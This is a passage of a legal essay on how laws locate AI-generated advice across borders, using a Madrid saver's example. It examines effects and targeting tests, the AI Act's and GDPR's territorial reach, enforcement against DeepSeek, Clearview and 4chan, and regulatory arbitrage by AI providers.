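An effects test, which comes mainly from competition law, places conduct where its consequences fall. The 1945 *Alcoa* case involved foreign aluminium producers that had agreed to limit their output. An American appeal court held that American law could apply to agreements made abroad if they were intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. The CJEU accepted a similar idea in its 2017 judgment on the chipmaker Intel, for conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. These limits are needed because, in a connected economy, almost any large transaction has some effect almost everywhere.

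The saver's loss would fall in Spain, and it was foreseeable. It may not have been immediate, since the advice could harm her only if she chose to follow it. It is not substantial by the standards of competition law, which protects markets, but a law that protects individual clients should count one client's loss of several thousand euros as substantial. Applying the effects test therefore requires first deciding what the rule is meant to protect.

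If the saver later uses an AI agent that recommends American shares and buys them for her on the New York Stock Exchange, the effects fall in two countries. She would bear any loss in Madrid, but many agents built on the same model could move prices in New York if they all bought at once.

American courts used a test of this kind for securities fraud until the Supreme Court abandoned it in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia and alleged a fraud that began at its subsidiary in Florida. The Court rejected their claim, holding that the main American anti-fraud rule covers only securities listed on American exchanges and other securities bought or sold in the United States. Congress quickly passed a provision intended to restore a wider test for cases the government brings, but lawyers disagreed about whether it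 worked.

Under *Morrison*, the agent's purchase in New York would fall under that rule wherever the saver was sitting, while the earlier recommendation would remain a matter for Spain. The CJEU similarly assigned separate places to the jaw scan and the remote care in DrSmile. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) supports the same approach for agents generally. It argues that the rules an agent triggers depend on its field, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects, and that its internal design matters little. A provider should therefore begin by listing everything the agent does, and to whom. For the saver's agent, the list would include a recommendation, an order and a payment, each of which might have a different place.

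The drawback is that there may be no authority that sees the whole transaction. If the agent chose an unsuitable share and also bought it at a bad price, the Spanish supervisor would examine the choice and the American supervisor would examine the trade. Dividing the agent's work by country could hide the risks that Reed and colleagues describe, which arise only when the parts are combined.

### The country the provider targets

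Targeting means directing a service at people in a particular country. The leading European case on how to recognise it, *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), joined two holiday disputes. An Austrian, Mr Pammer, had a contract with a German shipping company for a voyage by freighter to the Far East, which an intermediary had advertised online. A German, Mr Heller, had booked rooms at the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria. EU law lets consumers keep such disputes in their home courts if the trader directs its activities to their country, and the CJEU had to decide when a trader does this through a website.

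The Court reasoned that traders who pay for older forms of advertising abroad show that they want customers there. A website reaches every country at no extra cost, so consumers' ability to open it does not show that the trader wants their business. The Court therefore required evidence from before the contract that the trader was minded to do business with consumers in the country concerned.

If a trader names a country as one it serves, or pays a search engine to help consumers there find its site, that is clear enough evidence that it directs its activity to that country. Other signs, which may need to be combined, include a telephone number with an international code, a domain name such as ".com", reviews by foreign customers, directions for travelling from abroad, and a language or currency other than the trader's own. An email or postal address and the trader's usual language do not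 count. The trader's business there need not be large. The Court noted that the European Parliament had rejected wording that would have required a trader to direct its activity to other countries "in a substantial way".

Some of these signs work badly for AI assistants. An assistant can write Spanish because its training data contained Spanish, along with dozens of other languages. Read literally, the language sign would mean that a provider targets every country whose language its model can write. Spanish is also the first language of tens of millions of people in the United States. The list of countries where a service is available is much better evidence. Large providers publish these lists, and on the Court's reasoning one that includes Spain is nearly conclusive. Prices in euros would be further evidence. Targeting therefore assigns the Madrid saver's case to Spain.

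The company could still argue that it offered Spaniards a general assistant, not investment advice. That argument would fail under the rule in *Pammer*, because the saver's subscription is the kind of contract the company sought in Spain. But that rule decides which court hears a consumer's case. A licensing authority would also have to ask whether the company was in the business of advising, as discussed in the previous section. EU data protection law also uses signs of targeting, and under the AI Act, it also matters where people use a system's output.

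Users can defeat a targeting test by hiding their location. Suppose the provider limits a finance feature to the United States, as OpenAI did with account linking, and the saver uses a virtual private network (VPN) to make her connection appear to come from Texas. The provider did not target Spain, but under the user test it unknowingly gave unlicensed advice there. The targeting test seems fairer to the provider here. However, the saver may give an assistant clues that a website would not get, such as writing that she lives in Madrid, asking about Spanish tax or linking a Spanish bank account.

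The CJEU faced a comparable problem with the shipping company, which had found its customer through an intermediary's website. It told the national court to ask whether the company was, or should have been, aware of the foreign side of the intermediary's business. Under that test, a provider that blocked Spain and was fooled by one VPN user would have a good defence, but one whose own records showed thousands of Spanish billing addresses would not. Extending this test from billing records to conversations would be harder to justify, because the provider would have to search its users' chats for clues about where they live.

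### The argument from purpose

The failures of the individual tests suggest a more general argument, which runs as follows.

1. An AI model is a set of numbers that can exist in many identical copies. An answer from it depends on several events: a developer trained the model, a provider offered it, a data centre computed the answer and a user read it.
2. These events can happen in different countries, and no physical fact makes any one of them the true place of the advice.
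3. If the law needs a place, lawmakers must therefore choose one of these events, or some other link such as the provider's target market.
4. A good choice is one that serves the reason for having the rule.
5. The rules that bear on one conversation have different reasons, such as sharing out tax, protecting clients or keeping markets honest.
6. The test should therefore follow from the purpose of each rule, and one conversation may have different places under different rules.

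The table applies the five tests to the saver in each situation described so far, to show roughly how much the second premise matters.

| Test | At home in Madrid | Travelling in Japan | Posing as a Texan by VPN | Open model on her laptop | Agent buying in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Ireland | Wherever there is capacity | Wherever there is capacity | Spain | Wherever there is capacity |
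| Provider's establishment | United States | United States | United States | No provider | United States |
| User's location | Spain | Japan or Spain | Spain | Spain | Spain |
| Effect | Spain | Spain | Spain | Spain | Spain and United States |
| Targeting | Spain | Spain, perhaps Japan | United States | No provider | Spain |

The first three premises also apply outside AI. A telephone call between two countries has no single natural place, and a company may be registered in Delaware and managed from California, with much of its taxable profit in Ireland. Lawyers already treat a company as located in different places for different purposes. This makes the argument less novel but more secure, because it relies only on what courts and legislatures already do.

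Under the Commission's 1997 text, a bank's advertising in another country did not affect whether it had to notify its supervisor, but it could affect which country's law governed a consumer's contract with the bank. The Commission added that its characteristic-performance test did not decide questions of tax. A single loan could therefore be placed in one country for supervision and another for the contract, because the two rules had different functions. Likewise, when the saver travels to Japan, AI advice about her savings and advice about her cold tablets call for different tests.

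The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because a rule may serve its purpose perfectly and still be impossible to follow.

### Can providers have one predictable answer?

Providers can object that purposes conflict and that they need one answer they can rely on. Even a single law can have conflicting aims. Those of the 2011 patients' rights directive include easier access to care in other countries, safe, high-quality care, and respect for each state's control of its own health system. Different legitimate purposes can also lead to different places. The CJEU emphasised access and located care in the provider's state, while American medical boards emphasise the safety of local patients and locate it in the patient's state.

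Mutual trust can't fully explain the difference either. Most doctors trained in the United States sit the same national licensing examinations, so American states might be expected to accept each other's licences more readily than EU states do. Someone has to rank the purposes, and a provider cannot know in advance how a court will rank them.

Doubt about basic concepts also deterred some banks from offering services in other member states, as the Commission acknowledged in 1997. The EBA reported that only 7 per cent of consumers used financial services from another EU country in 2016, though unclear rules are at most part of the reason, since it also mentioned language and consumer preferences. An AI provider may have users in more than a hundred countries. A large provider could pay for legal opinions on each country, while a small one would probably withdraw or ignore the question.

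This is a strong objection to letting courts work out a rule's purpose after the event, but a weaker one to letting purpose decide the test. A legislature can weigh the purposes once and write the result into a fixed rule, as the EU did when it placed telemedicine in the provider's state. Providers can then look up the answer before they start, even if it differs for tax, health and investment advice.

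EU sales tax shows that a user-based test can also be predictable. Since 2015, companies that sell electronic services to EU consumers have generally had to charge VAT at the rate of the customer's home country, wherever the company is. Sellers can rely on listed evidence, such as the customer's billing address, bank details, IP address and SIM card country code, and two items that agree are normally enough. Under a similar presumption for investment advice, the saver would remain a Spanish client while she travelled in Japan. The presumption would often defeat a VPN as well, because a paying customer's billing address and bank card would outweigh the apparent connection from Texas. For medical questions, where physical presence matters more, the assistant could ask the patient where she is, as American doctors often do at the start of a video appointment.

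Anyone who wants a single test for every rule also has to say who should be able to predict its result. If the test is where the provider is established, the provider always knows the answer, and it can move if it dislikes the local rules. The saver would have to find out which company provided the assistant, where it was based and what protection she had under that country's law. Under a test based on her residence, she would not have to find out any of this, and the provider would only need to know where she lives.

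An establishment test is still reasonable if the client's state has good grounds to rely on the provider's supervisor. Within the EU, shared rules and duties to cooperate supply some of those grounds, but member states did not want to depend on them entirely. The E-Commerce Directive lets a state act against an individual online provider based in another member state if the provider seriously endangers certain public interests, such as consumer protection. In 2003 the European Commission published a communication to help states use this power against providers of online financial services. The Commission and most member states had rejected a broader, temporary exemption for such services because they thought case-by-case measures gave enough protection. The Madrid saver's provider has no EU supervisor on whom Spain could rely.

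The best test for a licensing rule meant to protect clients who cannot judge advice for themselves is therefore the client's usual residence, with a VAT-style presumption and a defence for providers that made a real effort to stay out of the country. This test places the saver's advice in Spain, even during her trip to Japan. It also places the agent's recommendation there, but leaves the agent's trade in New York to American law. It does not protect her when she uses the model on her laptop, because there is no business to license. Protection in that case would have to come from other rules, such as those on what developers may release or how funds may be sold to the public.

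## Laws that follow the user, and how they are enforced abroad

Two EU laws already follow people in the Union, much as a residence test would, and apply even to companies with no office there. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and their underlying models, largely as products. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, regulates what organisations do with information about people. The Madrid saver may therefore have some rights against the California company whether or not it needed a licence, although those rights may be hard to enforce in California.

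### Whom the AI Act covers

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists seven groups that the Act covers, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put systems into service there, wherever they are established. A company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The California company is therefore covered for both its assistant and its model if it offers the assistant to people in Spain, including on a free plan. If the Berlin firm builds a savings app on that model, it is the provider of the app, and the California company remains the provider of the model.

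Point (a) also partly fills the gap that licensing law leaves when the saver runs an open-weight model on her laptop, where nobody is advising her. A developer that publishes a model for download in Europe can count as placing it on the market, although the Act relaxes some documentation duties for open models.

Point (b) covers deployers in the Union, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. A Madrid bank whose staff consult the assistant is a deployer, but the saver is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Points (d), (e) and (f) cover importers and distributors, manufacturers that sell AI with a product under their own name, and the representatives of foreign providers. Point (g) covers affected persons in the Union, such as the saver, whom the Act protects but places no duties on.

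Point (c) goes furthest. It covers providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *Recital 22*, in the Act's preamble, explains the reason with an example. Without this rule, a European company could avoid the Act by hiring a foreign firm to do high-risk work with AI, sending it European data and getting back only the results, because nobody would have supplied or run the system in Europe.

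### An email from São Paulo

Suppose a consultant in São Paulo asks an American model to analyse the Luxembourg fund, edits the result and emails it to a client in Spain. She is a deployer because she uses the model professionally and under her own authority. The client reads the analysis in Spain and acts on it, so the output is used there in any ordinary sense. Point (c) therefore covers her, even though she has no office, staff or server in Europe.

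The Act does not specify how much of the text she could rewrite before it stopped being the system's output. It is also inconsistent about use: point (c) applies where the output "is used" in the Union, but the recital has "intended to be used". If her client in São Paulo forwards the analysis to a cousin in Seville, the consultant comes under EU law without knowing it on the first wording, but not on the second. EU courts use recitals to explain an article, not to contradict it, but the narrower reading still seems better, because otherwise any forwarded email could bring a stranger under the Act. It also fits the reasoning in *Pammer*, where the CJEU required evidence that the trader sought foreign customers. The choice of reading also determines whether the Act covers a provider that blocked Spain but had a user there who got around the block with a VPN.

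Even on the wide reading, the Act would require very little of the consultant. Its heavier duties apply to listed high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues explain that an AI agent that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that gives investment advice falls under MiFID. If she scored loan applicants for a Spanish bank instead, her case would be close to the recital's example, and she would eventually have to follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, keep logs and suspend the system if risks emerged. Her bigger concern with a fund analysis is whether Spain considers it a personal recommendation that needs a licence, which may depend on whether she or the client made the first approach.

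### Which duties apply now

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dates below come from Cooley's article, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

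| From | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on especially harmful uses, such as manipulative systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation, copyright and other duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI; enforcement begins for the duties above |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026; new bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content |
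| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

So the saver's provider must now make clear to her that she is talking to a machine, and must not manipulate her in the ways the Act bans. If she thinks it has broken these rules, where she should complain depends on whether the same company made the assistant and its underlying model. The Commission's AI Office supervises assistants where it did, and takes complaints through an online tool. National authorities supervise most others, including the Berlin firm's app.

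The Act also requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative there, in writing, before it supplies a high-risk system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*. The representative checks that the technical paperwork exists, keeps it available for ten years, hands over information and logs on request, and cooperates with investigations. Authorities may contact the representative instead of the provider. The purpose, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, is to ensure that a person established in the Union can always supply the necessary information about a system's compliance.

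Providers of general-purpose models have had a similar duty to appoint a representative since August 2025, with an exception for many open models. Friedl (2025) says the maximum fine for ignoring the requirement is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that representatives can also be fined. The requirement does not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027. The saver's assistant is not high-risk, so its provider needs a representative for the model but not for the assistant.

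A representative is useful mainly as a source of documents. It need not hold any of the provider's money, and if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and inform the authorities. The authorities then lose their contact in Europe, and a provider already willing to ignore the Act may not appoint another.

### The GDPR's two triggers

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to companies not established in the Union when they handle personal data about people who are in the Union for certain purposes. The handling must relate either to offering those people goods or services, whether or not they pay (point (a)), or to monitoring their behaviour that takes place in the Union (point (b)).

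Many large AI providers serve Europeans through a subsidiary, often in Ireland, so the GDPR applies through that subsidiary, usually under a single lead regulator. If the saver's California company has only rented servers in Ireland, they would probably not count as an establishment under the GDPR either. The offering test then depends on much the same signs of targeting as in *Pammer*.

The GDPR protects people who "are in the Union", whether or not they live there, so a Japanese tourist who uses the assistant in Madrid is covered. The saver's position is weaker during her trip to Japan, although a company that signed her up as a Spanish customer could hardly claim that it stopped offering her a service when she left Spain.

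Monitoring matters most when the provider never sought Spanish users. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of tracking people online and profiling them to predict their preferences. A website that answers one question does not do this, but an assistant that remembers the saver's income, debts and worries for a year and uses them to shape its answers comes much closer. If she reached it through a VPN, the provider could deny that it had offered her a service in Spain but still have to justify profiling her there.

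The GDPR probably doesn't apply to the consultant in São Paulo if her client is a company and the analysis contains no information about individuals. It would apply if she advertised personal financial reports to people in Spain and used an AI model to process their salaries and savings. A single private client who found her without any advertising would be a borderline case.

The GDPR does not require a licence to discuss funds with a Spaniard, and the AI Act sets no entry requirement for an ordinary assistant beyond the duties in the table. Where the AI Act does require an assessment before sale, it covers the system, not whether a particular recommendation suits a particular client. The saver can demand a copy of her data under the GDPR, which should include the conversation and anything the assistant remembers about her. That would be valuable evidence in a dispute about the fund, but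 she would still need to find another law that required the provider to give her good advice.

### DeepSeek and Italy

The Chinese company DeepSeek was a test of how far European law reaches almost as soon as its assistant became famous. It released its app worldwide on 15 January 2025, but people in Italy had been able to use its web chat since November 2023, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what the company did with Italians' data.

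DeepSeek replied the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the two companies behind the service said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante confirmed that the app was gone but found that the website still worked, with limits on new registrations, and that existing users could log in. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately and opened an investigation.

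The Garante's order against DeepSeek rests on Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR, but gives little reasoning on why that article applies. The Garante considered it beyond doubt that the companies offered their service to people in Italy. Under the GDPR, however, it is not enough that a website is accessible in a country, and some of the evidence pointed the other way. The privacy policy was only in English, which the Garante treated as a breach of the duty to inform Italians, but DeepSeek could have cited this as a sign that it was not seeking Italian users. The stronger evidence that it was seeking them is that its app had been in Italian stores for two weeks. The Garante also listed the lack of an EU representative among the breaches, and American companies can be fined over this requirement too. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of the chatbot service Character.AI 158,000 euros, partly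 for appointing its representative late, as Radiocor's *AI* reported.

Dataconomy's *The first stone* (2025) reported that some people in Italy who already had the app were still getting answers after the order. What happened afterwards is unclear. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* reports that the service returned only after DeepSeek made data protection commitments, but the Garante does not seem to have published any.

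Italy's consumer and competition authority, the AGCM, then had more success. It objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and that its one short warning was in English. DeepSeek did not answer the AGCM's letter of 2 April 2025, so the authority published notice of the case in its bulletin in June. By September DeepSeek had hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing and offered a settlement. In its *Formulario impegni* (2025), the list of commitments it filed, DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type. It also promised to add a notice after answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, telling users to check them, and to train its staff in Italian consumer law. The AGCM accepted the commitments on 16 December, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*,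 and Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) described them as binding.

Within eight months, DeepSeek, which had denied being in the Italian market, was designing pages for it. This was probably because the AGCM's demands were easier to meet than the Garante's. The Garante objected to core parts of the service, including the storage of users' data in China, while the AGCM wanted translation, a banner and some further work on accuracy that DeepSeek presumably wanted to do anyway. The changes also show how narrowly a provider can tailor its service. DeepSeek shows the Italian terms of use to users whose internet address is in Italy, but it shows the warnings whenever the question is in Italian, so an Italian on holiday in Lisbon who asks a question in Italian sees the warnings but not the Italian terms.

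OpenAI had made a similar calculation in 2023, when the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The company had a representative in Europe but no office there. It withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object and an age check.

### Clearview and the meaning of monitoring

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces and security agencies a tool for searching them. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it about 7.5 million pounds and ordered it to delete the data of people in Britain. Reed and colleagues list French, Italian and Greek decisions against the company from the same year. Clearview had no British office and, after some early trials with police, no British customers. It appealed, arguing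 that British data protection law did not apply to it.

The UK GDPR has the same two triggers. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, accepted that Clearview's work related to monitoring people in Britain. But it cancelled the fine and order because Clearview's customers were all foreign police and security bodies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope.

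The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 7 October 2025. It held that the exclusion for state activities did not protect a private company that sells to foreign governments. It also interpreted monitoring to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later use, even if no person is watching and another organisation eventually uses the data. On that interpretation, Clearview was monitoring people itself as well as helping its customers do so. The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal.

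The ruling does not bind Spanish courts, but the wording it interprets came from the EU, and the broad reading would make it easier to treat an assistant's long-term memory as monitoring. One important difference is that the saver chose to tell the assistant about her finances, while most people in Clearview's database did not know they were in it.

The Clearview case is a discouraging example of enforcement. More than three years after fining the company, the ICO had established only that it had been entitled to consider a fine. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have together fined Clearview about 90 million euros, and it appears to have paid none of it. The Dutch authority, which imposed the largest of these fines, in 2024, said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible.

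### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to foreign websites that host users' content if the sites have links with the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of British users. Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked the American message board 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for information about its revenue. It received no satisfactory reply and opened an investigation in June 2025. In August it provisionally found a breach, and 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands had no force in the United States, citing the constitutional protection of free speech among other grounds. On 13 October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, and continued to investigate the site. 4chan's lawyer had already said it would not pay.

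The sums in the 4chan case are small, but it raises a constitutional problem that Clearview's did not. Clearview argued mainly about the scope of British law, while 4chan argued that the US Constitution protects it from the British demand. A provider of financial advice would have a weaker constitutional argument, because American states and federal agencies also license advisers, though American courts do treat some professional advice as protected speech.

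The Act covers content that users share with each other, so an assistant's private advice generally falls outside it. Reed and colleagues point out that in February 2026 Ofcom said it could investigate illegal AI images on the social network X but not their creation by the standalone Grok assistant.

### Levers that need no consent

When a foreign provider ignores an order, a state can still give orders to companies on its own territory. In the best documented recent attempt, Berlin's data protection commissioner turned to app stores after concluding that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending Germans' data to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from german app stores* reported that DeepSeek had no branch in the EU, but that its app was available in German and aimed at users in Germany. An app in German is better evidence of targeting than a model that can write German, because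 someone had to choose to translate the app. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked the company on 6 May to withdraw the app or make its data transfers lawful. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

That law obliges platforms to consider such a notice but leaves the decision to them. In August the app was still available, Google had refused to remove it and Apple had not responded, according to *Berlin pushes back* in Pulse-Z, a small outlet that was apparently the only one to follow up. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* raises the more basic objection that this method makes two companies the judges of complicated legal disputes and could leave an app unlawful in one member state and acceptable in the next. A binding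 court order would take the decision away from the companies. Even then, removal from a store mainly prevents new downloads, as Italians who already had DeepSeek on their phones discovered, and the website stays open.

A court or regulator can order internet access providers to block a website. In the UK, Ofcom can ask a court for such an order under the Online Safety Act. Anyone with a VPN can get around the block. Blocks can also cut off unrelated sites, because many sites share the same internet addresses. Since early 2025, access providers in Spain, acting on court orders won by the football league, have blocked addresses that carry pirated matches. These blocks have repeatedly cut off the sites of uninvolved businesses.

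Blocking a service is even less effective for AI because other companies may be able to offer the same model. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, and within days of the Italian order other companies, including American ones, were offering the model from their own servers. The order still served the Garante's purpose, since the data no longer went to China. Blocking would do less for a regulator worried about bad investment advice, because users could get the same answers from another company.

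Governments can also act through payment firms. Since 2006 the United States has made banks and card networks refuse payments to foreign gambling sites, and Ofcom can ask a court to make payment and advertising companies withdraw their services from a website. This could hurt a provider that depends on subscriptions, but it would not affect a free assistant that shows no advertisements. The saver could also pay through an app store or another company's bundle, and her bank would then see only the name of the store or that company.

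Local partners work best where a regulated firm stands between the provider and the client. The FCA requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that the supplier cooperates with the regulator and gives it access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues argue that such rules have pushed suppliers into offering special contract terms for financial firms, which indirectly brings the suppliers under supervision. Since 2025 the Treasury has also been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability. Designated suppliers are subject to testing and annual self-assessment, but the power is meant to prevent outages, not poor advice. Neither the outsourcing rules nor the Treasury's power helps the Madrid saver, who dealt with the assistant directly. If the Berlin firm had sold her the service, Spanish officials could pursue the firm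 through German ones.

A state's strongest means of enforcement is seizing property within its reach, such as a provider's subsidiary, bank account or servers, or money a local customer owes the provider. But a company can operate in a country without having any such property there, as 4chan does in Britain, and a state that seizes property too readily gives other companies a reason to keep theirs elsewhere.

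The saver's own lawsuit might be easier to enforce abroad than a regulator's fine. Many American states have a uniform law under which their courts generally recognise foreign money judgments, though not fines, so a Spanish judgment ordering the California company to repay her losses would have a chance there. She would first have to win her case in Spain, and the legal costs in both countries would be hard to justify for a loss of 4,000 euros. A consumer organisation with several thousand similar claims could find them worth paying.

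The outcome of most of these cases depended on whether the provider wanted the market. OpenAI and DeepSeek had users in Italy worth keeping, and both changed their services, though DeepSeek did so publicly only when the changes were easy to make. Clearview had no British business left to protect, and 4chan considered the demand worse than the risk of losing British readers. This suggests that a state with many paying users can expect considerable compliance without seizing anything, and that a small state with the same law can expect much less.

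### One state's rule and everybody's

An individual country has an incentive to apply its own rules to foreign AI suppliers because, as Reed and colleagues stress, the developer may be the only party that knows about some of the risks. A legal duty is more likely than a request to get answers from a developer in California.

Every other regulator can reason in the same way, and the developer would then have to satisfy many national regimes whose demands overlap and sometimes contradict each other. Reed and colleagues conclude that enrolling foreign suppliers makes obvious sense from a national perspective but "from a global perspective, much less so". They expect less trouble in financial services, where regulators coordinate closely, than in online content, where countries disagree about what people may say. They also warn that a supplier's own government may object to another country regulating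 it, and advise British regulators to move cautiously unless that government regulates the supplier similarly.

Governments have begun to object when companies apply foreign rules to their citizens. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned large technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy foreign laws could break American law. A company facing such a conflict can't follow the strictest rule everywhere, so it has to build separate versions for different countries or leave some of them.

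The argument is persuasive about costs, though Reed and colleagues don't measure them, and Microsoft, one of the suppliers that would be affected, funded the research. It is less decisive for AI assistants than for older online services, because a provider can instruct the same model to answer differently in Spain and in Britain. DeepSeek's Italian warnings suggest that small national differences are cheap to make. Leaving suppliers alone would also leave clients to bear the harm from bad advice, and their own regulators could do nothing.

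The size of the problem depends on what each state requires. If two hundred states each required a warning like Italy's, a provider could comply by translating the warning. If each required its own licence, with local staff, capital and inspections, providers would probably serve the large markets and block the rest.

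## Regulatory arbitrage: what it is and when it pays

Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging a business so that lighter rules apply. A provider can try this when it wants to stay in a country without obeying that country's rules. The term comes from finance, where arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. Companies and regulators use the term loosely, often for any legal manoeuvre they dislike.

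### The same business under a different rule

*Regulatory Arbitrage* (Fleischer, 2010) defines the practice as exploiting a gap between a deal's economics and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) repeats Fleischer's example of a company that would be better governed under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Incorporating there changes the company's legal home but not its business.

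Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, gives two conditions for regulatory arbitrage. The product must do the same job for the customer in either form, and the law must treat the forms differently in a way that is clear and lasting enough to plan around. For the arbitrage to pay, the saving must also exceed the cost of the arrangement. One of her examples is a swap, a contract to exchange future payments, which is worth the same to an investor whether the bank records it in New York or Dubai.

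The Madrid saver's advice easily meets the condition about the product, because she would read the same answer wherever the servers were. Whether the law would treat the provider differently depends on how Spain decides where the advice takes place. Under a server test, the company could avoid Spanish rules at almost no cost by renting machines in another country. Under a test based on where she lives, Spanish rules would still apply and the company would gain nothing by moving. Under an establishment test, the company would have to move its real base to avoid Spanish rules, which is expensive.

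Arbitrage differs from evasion, which means breaking a rule that applies. Arbitrage would still work if the regulator knew everything and could enforce every rule, but evasion would not. According to Pollman, the ride-hailing company Uber did both. It relied on ambiguities in employment law to class its drivers as contractors and avoid an employer's costs. It also used a tool called Greyball to show officials a fake version of its app, so that they could not book rides and gather evidence.

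Ordinary relocation changes the business. If the California company moved its managers and engineers to Dublin, Irish officials would gain real control over it, and it might have moved for the staff as much as for the rules.

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract business. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), an article for the legal site Lawfare, gives the example of Panama and Liberia, which compete to register ships that are run from elsewhere. The shipowners who register there are engaging in arbitrage. Firms can also exploit differences in rules that no government created to attract them. For example, Britain did not write its business test for investment advice with AI companies in mind.

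### Place, category and corporate structure

Arbitrage by place takes advantage of differences between countries' rules. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would be responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. An AI developer could do something similar with training, which fits a model to large amounts of text, much of it under copyright. The developer might train a model in a country with looser rules and sell it in Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that it remains an open question whether EU copyright law covers training done abroad.

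Arbitrage by category can work within one country because it changes a product's legal class. ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness data, may be an example. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the EU, a manufacturer's stated purpose largely decides whether software is a medical device, so heise online's *ChatGPT Health* infers that OpenAI is apparently trying to avoid that classification. But the statement may be true, and this would be arbitrage only if the service functioned as a diagnostic product despite it.

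Arbitrage by corporate structure splits one business among several companies so that no single company does everything the rule covers. Suppose the California company ran the assistant and a sister company collected a fee from the Luxembourg fund for each new investor. The company giving the advice could then argue that it earned nothing from recommending funds and was not in that business. Riles would count this as arbitrage by category. In her main example, which combines category and place, an offshore firm sells Americans the same investment services as a bank but need not hold a bank's reserves against losses, because it is not legally a bank and is not in the United States.

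Lawmakers can respond with rules based on a company's economic substance rather than its legal form, for example by treating the California company and its sister as one business. Fleischer lists four other constraints on arbitrage: the cost of restructuring, lawyers' concern for their reputations, their ethics, and politics. According to Pollman, Fleischer considered lawyers' reputational and ethical concerns almost trivial in practice.

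### Comply, evade or leave

In their law article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the wider contest as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply or evade. If a company evades, the government can tolerate this or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. The company can then leave the market.

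A country may therefore end up with no regulation, or companies may adapt their services, mix compliance with evasion, or leave. In this account, Google and Meta left China because they would not comply with its censorship laws.

Suppose a provider can earn 5 million euros a year in a country, and complying with its rules costs C million. If the provider serves the country without complying, the authorities act with probability p, which would cost it 20 million in penalties and lost access. Its choice is between earning 5 − C million by complying, 5 − 20p million on average by serving the country without complying, and nothing by leaving.

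| Cost of complying (C) | Chance of enforcement (p) | Comply | Serve without complying | Leave | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2 | 4 | 0 | Serve without complying |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 1 | 0 | Comply |
| 6 | 20% | −1 | 1 | 0 | Serve without complying |
| 6 | 30% | −1 | −1 | 0 | Leave |

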